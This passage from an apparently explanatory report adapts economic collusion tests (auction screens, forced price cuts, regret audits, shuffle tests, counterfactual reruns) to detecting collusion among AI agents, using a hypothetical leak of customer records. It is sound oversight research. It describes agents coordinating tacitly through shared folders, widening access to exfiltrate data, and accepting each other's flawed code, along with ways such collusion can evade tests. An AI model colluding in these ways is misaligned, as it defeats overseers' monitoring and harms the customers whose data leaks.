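Kawai and colleagues first tried this on Ohio auctions for school milk from 1980 to 1990. The state had accused three dairies near Cincinnati of letting incumbents keep their contracts. Overall, incumbents won 86% of the contracts that only the accused dairies bid for in an average year, only slightly more than the 81% they won where none of the accused dairies bid. These figures exclude two years in which the cartel broke down. The difference was much larger among near ties. Kawai and colleagues also tested about 11,000 public works auctions in northern Japan, where nobody had been charged but earlier research suggested collusion. They expected to find more collusion among the higher bids because cartels exist to raise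 prices.

| Auctions | How much likelier narrow winners were to be incumbents | How much more recent work narrow losers had |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, accused dairies only | 38 percentage points | Not tested |
| Ohio, other dairies only | 7 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Japan, higher bids | 26 points | 0.24 standard deviations |
| Japan, lower bids | 32 points | −0.05 standard deviations (not significant) |

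The Ohio result is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the accused dairies runs from about 2 to 73 points, and the difference between the two Ohio groups could be due to chance (p about 0.10). In Japan, recent workload followed the expected pattern but incumbency did not, because the gap was at least as large among the lower bids. Kawai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lower bids may also be non-competitive. They found no significant differences between bidders who narrowly came second and those who narrowly came third, which fits a cartel that cares only about who wins.

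Unobserved costs are much less of a problem for this test than for Bajari and Ye's, because a firm with a hidden advantage should still lose half of its near ties. But the test needs many near ties and bidders who can't predict each other's bids exactly. A cartel can also evade it by keeping the losing bids well above the winning one, although this leaves a suspicious gap that other tests can detect. Kawai and colleagues present their method as a screen to help regulators decide where to look, not as proof of collusion.

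The same idea applies directly to systems in which agents bid for tasks, and it may also help in analysing timing. Suppose agent C scans the staging area every hour, and B's permission changes are unrelated to the scans. Changes within five minutes of a scan should then fall before it about as often as after it. If 50 out of 60 fell before, the pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but a backup job that always starts five minutes before the hour would explain it well.

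### Measuring who benefits from whose actions

The auction tests look for bids that are inconsistent with competition. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measures how much each player's actions help the others, which requires no description of how colluders behave. It tests the method on poker, where players can collude using moves that are each legal.

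The method uses a program that estimates how much each player can expect to win from any position in the game. If player X raises the bet and Y's expected winnings increase by 8, X's action was worth +8 to Y. Adding up these changes over a game gives a collusion table. This is the example in the paper, with one misprint corrected and the effect of the cards left out:

| Effect on | X's actions | Y's actions | Z's actions |
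|---|---|---|---|
| X | −3 | +13 | +1 |
| Y | +8 | −6 | +2 |
| Z | −5 | −7 | −3 |

X and Y each hurt themselves and help each other. Mazrooei and colleagues computed two scores for each pair from these effects. The total impact is the sum of the effects that the pair's actions had on both members, which for X and Y is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The marginal impact is how much more each member helped its partner than the third player, added across both members, or (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

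They then created 14 poker programs and had every group of three play a million hands of a simplified game. Two pairs, one strong and one weak, colluded: each player valued its partner's winnings almost as much as its own. The programs also included "accidental colluders", which always played as if whoever sat to their left or right were a partner. Both colluding pairs ranked in the top four of 91 pairs on every version of the scores. The weak pair lost money overall, so looking for suspiciously successful players would have missed it.

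Accidental colluders filled the remaining places in the top four, and in some rankings a pair of them came first. The scores therefore identified pairs of players who helped each other but didn't show whether they meant to. Mazrooei and colleagues say a human expert might have to decide whether the collusion was intentional.

The method would have a bigger problem in a company's workflow because agents there, unlike poker players, are supposed to help each other. The best teams would therefore get some of the highest scores.

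*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) used a simpler measure, mutual information, which is how much knowing one player's action reduces uncertainty about another's. The measure worked well in poker and repeated games of rock paper scissors, but a shared trigger can also raise it. In the example of the failed test job, the mutual information between A's and B's actions is 0.27 bits out of a possible 0.72, and it falls to zero when the analyst calculates it separately for days with and without the trigger.

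### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several AI agents may run on the same model, which gives them a common cause that rival firms lack. Different models can also be alike, even when different companies made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%.

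Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Whatever caused this agreement, the models had no opportunity to conspire because they were only answering stored exam questions.

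More recent work also finds that different models can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by different models fail the same tests far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agents that repair permissions may well share mistakes too.

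*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of agents running on the same model and found it to be about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth is then

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

The same discount applies to suspicious coincidences. Suppose A, B and C each overlook the company's privacy rule on 10% of nights. If their lapses were independent, all three would overlook it on the same night only 0.1% of the time, so an analyst might take a shared lapse as strong evidence of an arrangement. Now suppose that the rule is worded ambiguously on 10% of nights, and each agent overlooks it on those nights with probability 0.8. All three then overlook it on 10% × 0.8³ = 5.1% of nights. If colluding agents would always overlook it, the likelihood ratio for collusion is about 1,000 against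 independent lapses but only about 20 against lapses with a shared cause.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. But if each model gets 90% right on the easy half of the questions and 50% right on the hard half, the figure is 66%, even if their results are independent within each half. The difficulty of the questions is a common cause of the models' results, like the failed test job.

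Some published correlations need the same caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, defined as the predicted probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have a correlation of 1, because their predictions are compared with the same outcomes. Part of the correlation between the models therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted, though the models may well share blind spots, as the paper suggests.

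Agents can also act alike because they reason alike about the same information. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents decide separately whether to use a limited resource. If they apply similar reasoning to the same history, they tend to make the same choice at once and overload the resource. Nobody plans the overload, and none of the agents benefits from it.

Agents that reason alike can also use that similarity to coordinate. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models on games that require players to coordinate without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better by picking focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone. Agent A could therefore leave records in the folder where any similar model would look first, and C could find them there without a message. When agents run on similar models, a lack of contact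 between them is weaker evidence against a plan.

### Shuffling the record

To test whether a pattern depends on the agents' interaction, researchers can scramble the record and see if the pattern survives. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this method on a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden total. After each round, every agent learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents couldn't send messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many others there were.

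The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the sum is too high, they all guess lower and make it too low, then all guess higher and make it too high again. A group does better if some agents adjust while others keep their guesses the same. Riedl therefore looked for synergy, which is information about the future that agents' guesses provide jointly but not separately. For example, suppose a light comes on only when two coins land on different sides. Neither coin alone helps predict the light, but the two together determine it.

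High synergy could be a coincidence or a result of the agents' individual habits, so Riedl compared it with the synergy in shuffled data. The table shows the procedure in a simple case with two agents, X and Y. Each number is how far a guess was above or below an equal share of the hidden total.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
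| Y, original | −5 | +5 | −5 | +5 |
| X, after a row shuffle | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| Y, after a row shuffle | −5 | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| X, after a time shift | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Y, after a time shift | +5 | −5 | +5 | −5 |

Riedl's data have one row per round. The row shuffle exchanges guesses between agents within a round, here in rounds 2 and 3. The group's total in each round stays the same, but the record no longer shows which agent made which guess. If synergy falls after this shuffle, it depended on agents having stable roles.

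The time shift moves one agent's guesses later by one or more rounds, and any pushed past the last round wrap to the start. Y still alternates between high and low, but its highs now coincide with X's highs, so the two no longer cancel. If synergy falls, it depended on how the agents' guesses lined up in time.

Riedl's main text describes the second shuffle this way, but the appendix describes a different version, which cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and rearranges the blocks in the same way for all agents. That keeps the agents lined up with one another and breaks only patterns that last longer than a block. The two versions test different things, so anyone repeating the analysis should specify which one they used.

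Either way, the test then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the synergy in the original record.
2. Shuffle the record at random and calculate the synergy again.
3. Repeat this 200 times or more.
4. Find the fraction of shuffled records with at least as much synergy as the original. If it is below 5%, chance is a poor explanation.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third had plain instructions, a third also had invented personalities, and a third had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. On a measure that compares pairs of agents, 32% of groups had significant synergy, far more than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence was weaker on a measure based on the group's total error, where only 3.5% of groups reached significance individually, although Riedl reports a highly significant result for all the groups combined.

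Shuffling doesn't rule out a common cause. All ten agents respond to the same feedback, and a time shift breaks both the alignment that the feedback creates and any alignment that the agents create themselves. Riedl therefore added another baseline of simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule and can't adapt to one another. Subtracting their behaviour from that of the ten agents leaves what the shared feedback can't explain.

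With this stricter baseline and a finer division of the guesses, only the groups whose members had been told to think about one another still showed synergy on the pairwise measure (p = 0.025). When Riedl instead removed a simple trend over time, those groups no longer showed significant synergy (p = 0.99), but the groups in the other two conditions did. Riedl attributes the conflict to sparse data. The result also depended heavily on what counted as uncoordinated behaviour, as in the disputes about correlated errors.

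The feedback in this game is both a common cause and a channel between agents, because each agent's guess changes the sum and so affects what the others learn. A company's error log can also be both. If agent B's repair causes a new error and agent A responds to it, B has influenced A through the log, even though both agents were only reading the same file.

### Applying the tests to A, B and C

The leak happened once, and an analyst can't run a shuffling test on data from a single night. The tests need records from many nights, such as a year in which A, B and C often worked in the same staging area. With those records, the tests can show whether the agents usually affect one another, which makes an interaction on the night of the leak more or less plausible.

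The analyst should start by listing shared triggers, including failed jobs, tickets, schedules and changes to the agents' model or instructions. Suppose the backup job failed on 40 nights in the past year. B widened access on 34 of those nights, and C sent files out of the staging area on 20. If B and C responded to each failure independently, we would expect both to act on about 34 × 20 / 40 = 17 nights. But all 20 of C's transfers happened on nights when B had widened access.

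To test this, the analyst keeps B's record as it is and randomly reassigns C's 20 transfers among the 40 nights. Only about 1% of these shuffles put every transfer on one of B's nights, so the failures alone are a poor explanation for the overlap. The shuffle has to stay within those 40 nights because moving C's transfers to nights without a failure would also break the effect of the shared trigger, and the analyst could mistake that effect for interaction between B and C.

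But a simple interaction explains the result. C can't send a file until B's change lets C read it, as happened in the accident.

The symmetry test provides a little more evidence by checking whether B treats similar access requests from agents in other departments as it treats C's. Suppose B grants 90% of C's requests and 40% of comparable ones. That difference would be surprising if B just repairs whatever permission error appears, so it is evidence against an accident. It would be equally expected if an engineer had given C a special role in a migration or if B and C had a private arrangement.

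| Finding | Shared trigger only | Accident through the folder | Planned migration | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents act together more often than chance predicts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They still do when the analyst compares only similar nights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's actions make C's job easier | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B favours C over similar agents | No | No | Probably | Probably |

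Agents can interact without knowing that they are working together. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents that had never been told about other agents had access to a store of notes, which their instructions described as a convenience for themselves. They read and used results that other agents had left there. A shuffle test could correctly find that such agents depend on one another, but as the paper acknowledges, this wouldn't establish that they intended to coordinate.

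The last two columns of the table are identical because a planned migration and a joint plan differ only in whether they were authorised, so more data would not make the columns differ. Courts have a similar difficulty with rival firms whose prices move in parallel. Some economists try to learn more by forcing one firm's price to change and watching how the others respond.

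## How economists test pricing algorithms for collusion

A record of high prices does not show their cause. The sellers may have high costs, or their pricing software may never have learned that a lower price would earn more. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But two copies of UCB kept prices close to the ceiling, even though UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't predict how a rival will react.

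Economists therefore want to know what would happen if one seller cut its price. If the sellers are colluding, the rival should retaliate.

### How a threat keeps prices high

In Harrington's example of tacit collusion, the punishment for undercutting was permanent, but a short one can also deter it. Suppose two firms each earn 10 per period while both charge a high price. A firm that undercuts the other earns 16 in that period. The other can punish it by starting a price war, in which each firm earns 6 per period.

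| What the firm does | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Undercuts, then faces one period of punishment | 16 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| Undercuts, then faces two periods of punishment | 16 | 6 | 6 | 28 |

The firm gains 6 by undercutting and loses 4 in each period of punishment. It is 2 ahead after one period of punishment but 2 behind after two, so the threat of two periods is enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

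These totals count future profit at full value. If a firm values each period's profit at only a fraction δ of the previous period's, two periods of punishment deter it when

4δ + 4δ² ≥ 6,

which requires δ to be at least about 0.82. At δ = 0.7, it takes three periods to deter the firm. Below 0.6, even a permanent price war would not.

When the threat of punishment works, neither seller undercuts the other, so the punishment never happens and the record contains only steady high prices. Two sellers that had never tried a lower price would leave the same record. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to make one seller cut its price and see whether the other punishes it.

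### Forcing an algorithm to cut its price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much profit, now and later, each price would bring in each situation. In their experiment, a situation was the pair of prices that two competing programs had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each period, a program updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

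new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α determined how quickly new results replaced old ones, and δ was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They exchanged no messages and had no instructions to cooperate.

Each pair of programs ran until neither program's pricing strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 to several million periods. By then, profits were typically 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

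Calvano and colleagues then made one program cut its price for a single period, after which both programs went back to pricing as they had learned to. On average across 1,000 pairs, the rival cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the total profit of the program that made it.

The price changes also looked like punishment. The competitive price in this market was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was to 1.43 or only to 1.74. After the smaller cut, the program that had made it also dropped to almost the same price as its rival. Programs that were just drifting back to their usual prices would not be expected to move further away first.

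Two controls supported this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish rivals, and punishment doesn't deter programs that ignore future profit. Both kinds earned profits only modestly above the competitive level.

### Whether the punishment is real

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes later found high prices under these conditions, among programs that had no memory or ignored the future. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, called this spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, which depends on a threat. They traced it to the way the programs explored. Asker and colleagues had started their programs with profit estimates that were much too high. Whenever a program tried a price, its estimate for that price fell and it moved on to another, until the estimates matched the profits it was earning. But the rival was also changing its prices,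 so a program could give up on a price because of results that were soon out of date.

In the 2023 experiment, each unit cost 1 to make and the monopoly price was 2. Programs without memory that explored in this way settled well above cost. When they explored at random instead, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Tests with forced price cuts supported this diagnosis. Programs that explored at random, remembered past prices and valued future profit punished the cuts, while the programs with spuriously high prices did not.

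An investigator can use the same control on other systems. If prices stay high after the programs lose the ability to punish, the threat of punishment isn't needed to explain the high prices.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, questioned whether the apparent punishment was a strategy for protecting high prices. They observed that price increases also set off price wars, although a cartel has little reason to punish a firm for raising its price, since that firm usually loses customers to its rival. Some programs settled on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and punished departures from them. The programs may have learned to react to any unfamiliar price, whether or not it was an attempt to cheat.

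Calvano and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of this argument in their 2023 paper. They pointed out that some textbook collusive strategies also punish price increases, so the collusion would still be genuine, but they admitted that the behaviour was puzzling. A rival that starts a price war after every price change does make undercutting unprofitable, which helps keep prices high. But this reaction is weaker evidence of a strategy meant to punish undercutting than a reaction to cuts alone would be. An investigator should therefore force price increases as well as cuts.

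Threats and poor learning can also occur in the same kind of market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both among Q-learning programs that trade an asset using private information. Large orders move the price against the programs, so they earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. When there was little random trading by others, the programs sustained this caution by threatening to trade aggressively. When there was more random trading, they became cautious because of a learning error called over-pruning.

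Suppose that a cautious order always earns 4, while an aggressive one earns either 15 or −5 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The program's estimate for the aggressive order is correct, and its learning rate is 0.15. If we ignore future profit, one bad result changes the estimate to

0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (−5) = 3.5.

The program now usually places the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one, so the error persists. A lucky result would raise the estimate to 6.5, but the program would then keep placing aggressive orders until some bad results corrected the estimate.

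Tran and Yu tested Q-learning traders that had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would do. When the researchers forced one trader to be more aggressive, the other didn't react, and the change was profitable. Traders that ignored the future were even more cautious. The traders were making the same error, not colluding, but an investigator who looked only at how much they traded would have suspected a cartel.

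### High prices without a threat or a mistake

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can be high even when no seller makes threats or fails to maximise profit. Economists had often assumed that one or the other was necessary. In the paper's model, one seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices end up far above the competitive level, even if the second seller considers only drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution, ignoring everything the first seller does.

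Suppose the product costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 100, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller randomly charges 100 half the time and 50 the other half. The first seller's algorithm learns to charge 99. At that price it makes half the sales and earns 49.50 on average, compared with 49 if it charged 49 and made every sale. The second seller makes a sale whenever it charges 50, so it earns 25 on average. Buyers pay an average of 74.50, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

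The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging 98. But the first seller's algorithm would learn to charge 97, and both sellers would soon lose most of their profit as they kept undercutting each other. This would affect the second seller much like a punishment, even though the algorithm is only learning from its own results.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result holds for any no-regret algorithm, as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. For some of these algorithms, they also found lotteries that give neither seller a reason to switch to another method. But if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level.

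If the first seller were forced to cut its price, the second wouldn't respond, because the lottery doesn't depend on the rival's price. This would rule out punishment, but it wouldn't show that the high prices were an accident. The second seller may have designed the lottery to keep its rival's prices up, or may have tried many lotteries and kept the most profitable one. The sales records would be the same either way, so the investigator would have to find out how the seller chose the lottery.

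An investigator also can't rule out punishment by checking that an algorithm doesn't use its rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn to punish themselves. After an algorithm cuts its price, its own later behaviour makes the cut unprofitable, whatever its rival does.

### Auditing a seller's own records

A regulator often can't force a seller to cut its price, but may be able to demand the seller's records. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed an audit that uses only one seller's data, including the prices it charged, how likely its algorithm was to choose each price, and how much it sold.

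From these data, the auditor estimates the seller's calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging a different price in all of the same periods. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out retaliation. A firm in the two-firm cartel described earlier could have earned 16 per period instead of 10 by undercutting, so its regret is 6 per period and it fails the audit.

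The auditor also has to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the algorithm must occasionally try some at random. Suppose a seller usually charges 10 but charges 9 in a few randomly chosen periods. It sells an average of 0.4 units per period at 10 and 0.7 at 9. Whether it should regret charging 10 depends on what each unit costs to make.

| Cost per unit | Profit at 10 | Profit at 9 | Regret from charging 10 |
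|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.40 | 3.50 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |

The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so passing means only that the prices would make sense for a competitive seller with some plausible cost, here anything above about 7.67. Hartline and colleagues call this plausible non-collusion. They acknowledge that a seller can still pass with high prices by acting as if its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

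Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, changed the test so that the auditor uses the highest regret compatible with the data. They found that algorithms could still pass by acting as if their costs were higher than they really were.

The no-threat result also means that a pass by one seller doesn't prove prices are competitive. In the lottery example, the first seller passes because 99 is its best price. The second fails because it sells nothing when it charges 100 but would have made sales at 98. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, average prices become competitive when both sellers in such a market have almost no calibrated regret. If the regulator audits only the first seller, that seller can pass while buyers pay 74.50 for something that should cost almost nothing.

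Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller that sets prices badly also has regret. The two copies of UCB near the price ceiling would fail, since either could have earned much more by undercutting the other. The audit is therefore more useful for deciding whether prices need correcting than for explaining why they are high.

Firms may also have coordinated before any algorithm set a price, by agreeing to adopt the same pricing software. Harrington (2024) proposes testing for this by checking whether the average price that adopters charge rises with the number of adopters. It should rise if firms coordinated their adoption decisions, but should not depend on the number of adopters if they decided independently.

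### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need so much training that some economists doubted whether their collusion would matter outside simulations, but language models can start setting prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running GPT-4 in a market modelled on the one in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment. In each of 300 periods, an agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

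One version of the instructions repeated that the agent should avoid harming profitability, while the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to those of a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. When they inserted sentences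 about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038.

The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could have affected prices by itself. But they did this for both kinds of sentence, so the erasure can't explain why one raised prices and the other lowered them. The experiment is good evidence that worrying about price wars makes these agents charge more, but it doesn't show that a price cut would start one.

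Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by measuring how an agent's price followed its rival's previous price in ordinary play. With the first version of the instructions, a drop of 1 in the rival's price was associated with a drop of about 0.10 in the agent's. They considered this consistent with reward and punishment. But a firm that cares only about its current profit also has reason to charge less when its rival does. Tran and Yu calculated that such a firm would match 29 to 44% of a rival's price cut in this market. They also found a positive relationship (0.21) for an agent whose goal covered only the current period, and which therefore had no reason to punish its rival.

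Tran and Yu therefore used forced cuts. They copied a running market, made one agent cut its price by 10% in the copy, and compared the rival's later prices in the two versions. They used the same random numbers in both versions so that, as far as possible, only the cut would differ. The method correctly detected punishment by Q-learning sellers, which responded with cuts 1.3 times as large.

Of the nine language-model sellers tested without further training, only one, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched each cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched only 37% of it. GPT-5.2 no longer punished cuts when its goal covered only the current period. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

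In 21 longer runs in February 2026, Fish and colleagues found a median price of 1.72 for GPT-5.2, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 can charge high prices and punish price cuts, but the evidence that it keeps prices high by punishing cuts comes from very few sessions. OpenAI has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

Most of the other agents appeared to follow simpler rules. Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts of money in the market by ten. This should not affect how competitive the prices are, but it did in six of the seven setups with open models that they tested this way. Some of these agents wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none retaliated.

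The best argument for forcing a price cut comes from Tran and Yu's experiments with small models they trained themselves. Some models trained against a rival that copied the model's last price, and others against a rival that often undercut the model. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run of each kind, with profits given as multiples of one period's competitive profit.

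| Rival during training | Profit per period when paired with a copy | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows | Gain or loss from making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| Often undercuts | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

Both pairs of algorithms charged about twice their costs and earned almost the same profits. Only the pair trained against an undercutting rival made cheating unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs. Even in those four runs, small price cuts were still profitable.

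The agents in that pair had learned to match price cuts because doing so was profitable against the rival they trained with. They had never practised keeping prices high together, so the punishment that supported their cartel was a by-product. Forcing an agent to cut its price can show that punishment sustains high prices, but not that the agents learned to punish for that purpose.

A model's behaviour also depends on how a company deploys it. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price every period and received a full history, including their rival's prices. Agents moved towards the competitive price when they received a summary of their results and set only the probabilities of different prices, once every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its prompt, so an investigator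 should test the whole system as the company ran it, including its memory and the information it received.

### Agents that do other kinds of work

Collusion can be hard to recognise even among sellers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market between them, and each agent's behaviour could pass for ordinary specialisation. Economists can at least calculate what competing sellers would have done, but nobody can calculate a competitive level of database maintenance to compare with A, B and C's work.

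Because C sent the customer records only once, the analyst can't learn anything about that night from a lack of retaliation. Testing for retaliation makes more sense for agents that meet repeatedly, such as Cahyono's pairs, which checked each other's code and often accepted work they should have rejected. If fear of retaliation sustains this habit, an agent that rejects its partner's work should then have its own work rejected more often, even when it is sound. The analyst can use the partner's usual rejection rate as the benchmark instead of a competitive price. For example, if the partner normally rejects 5% of sound work but rejects 40% from an agent that has just rejected its own, the increase could be retaliation. But if the partner also becomes stricter with everyone else, it may just have become more careful, much as Epivent and Lambin's algorithms also reacted to things other than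 cheating.

Two of the controls also carry over. If agents keep accepting bad work after losing their memory of earlier rounds, fear of retaliation can't be the reason. If they stop when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the file names, they were probably following a fixed habit, like the sellers whose prices depended on the currency unit.

The regret audit is harder to adapt because, like *Colosseum*'s measures, it needs a score for every alternative. Another problem is that a high enough cost can justify almost any price. This problem would be worse for agents with varied tasks, because an unrecorded instruction can justify almost any action. Widening a folder's permissions may look like a poor way for B to repair a backup job, but it would be reasonable if an engineer had told B to prefer repairs that keep the error from recurring. The analyst should get B's instructions instead of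 inferring them from its actions.

Even clear retaliation may be part of a legitimate design. Competing firms have no authority to punish each other for low prices, but a manager can tell code reviewers to be stricter with any agent that has been rejecting sound work. The reviewers would then show the same pattern of retaliation that the test counts as collusion, even though they were following instructions.

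## Rerunning the sequence with one thing changed

Forcing one seller to cut its price is a form of counterfactual probing, in which an investigator changes one condition, reruns the system and compares what the agents do. The method also works outside markets, as long as the company can restart its agents from an earlier point. For example, an analyst could rerun the night of the customer-records leak with the agents' messages blocked or with a fresh copy of agent B.

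### Closing a channel

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the state of the system just before the suspicious actions, including the agents' instructions and memories, the files and permissions, and any jobs waiting to run.
2. Restart copies of the system from that state many times without changing anything.
3. Restart the same number of copies with one thing changed.
4. Compare how often the harmful sequence runs to completion.

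The copies need a simulated outside address so that nothing leaks again. One rerun of each kind isn't enough, because a language model's output is partly random and the same state can lead to different actions.

Suppose the records reach the outside address in 30 of 40 runs when A, B and C can send each other messages, and in 6 of 40 when they can't. The rates are 75% and 15%, a difference of 60 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

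0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 40) = 0.60 ± 0.17,

or about 43 to 77 points. With only ten runs of each kind and the same rates, the margin would be 35 points instead of 17.

This is strong evidence that the sequence depends on the messages. It counts against the accident, in which the agents never wrote to one another and the records got out through the shared folder. But it isn't evidence of a bad purpose, because in a planned migration B might also wait for a message from A before opening the folder, and blocking messages would stop the migration too. If a migration and a joint plan were equally likely to produce a drop this large, the likelihood ratio between them would be 1.

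Six leaks happened without messages. If the agents in those runs passed the same information through file names once their messages stopped arriving, they were probably trying to reach the outcome. If each agent just did its usual job, the leaks look like accidents.

Other changes answer other questions.

| Change | What it tests | In the customer-records case |
|---|---|---|
| Close a channel | Whether the sequence needs that route | Block messages but leave the folder alone |
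| Scramble the messages | Whether their content matters, or only their arrival | Substitute messages from other nights |
| Replace a partner | Whether the behaviour depends on a particular agent | Restart C without its history |
| Remove a reward | Whether the agents are acting for that reward | Stop scoring agents on closed tickets |
| Wipe memory | Whether earlier experience sustains the behaviour | Delete all three agents' records of past nights |
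| Repair an obstacle | Whether the agents were working around a problem | Give the backup job the permission it lacked |
| Reveal that the outcome is forbidden | Whether the agents would carry on if they knew | State that customer records must stay in the company |

Repairing the backup job is the most useful of these changes for identifying an accident. If B only widened access to clear an error, it should leave the folder alone when there is no error. B would still have a reason to widen access under either a migration plan or a joint plan.

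If the rerun tells the agents that the outcome is forbidden, carrying on is more informative than stopping. Agents that had reacted separately should stop, and so should agents working on a migration, at least until an engineer confirms the approval. Colluding agents might also stop, because somebody has noticed. Carrying on still has an innocent explanation if the agents have a record of an approved exception.

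*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes another change, which keeps a text the same but alters who appears to have written it. The paper cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and other sources, such as a user's message or a tool's output. This raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 points. To test whether B favours C without needing a year of records, an analyst could send B the same access request under C's name and then under another agent's.

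### A rule that agents could not follow

The code-checking game that Cahyono used comes from Shi and colleagues, whose agents had no instructions to collude. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode has four stages:

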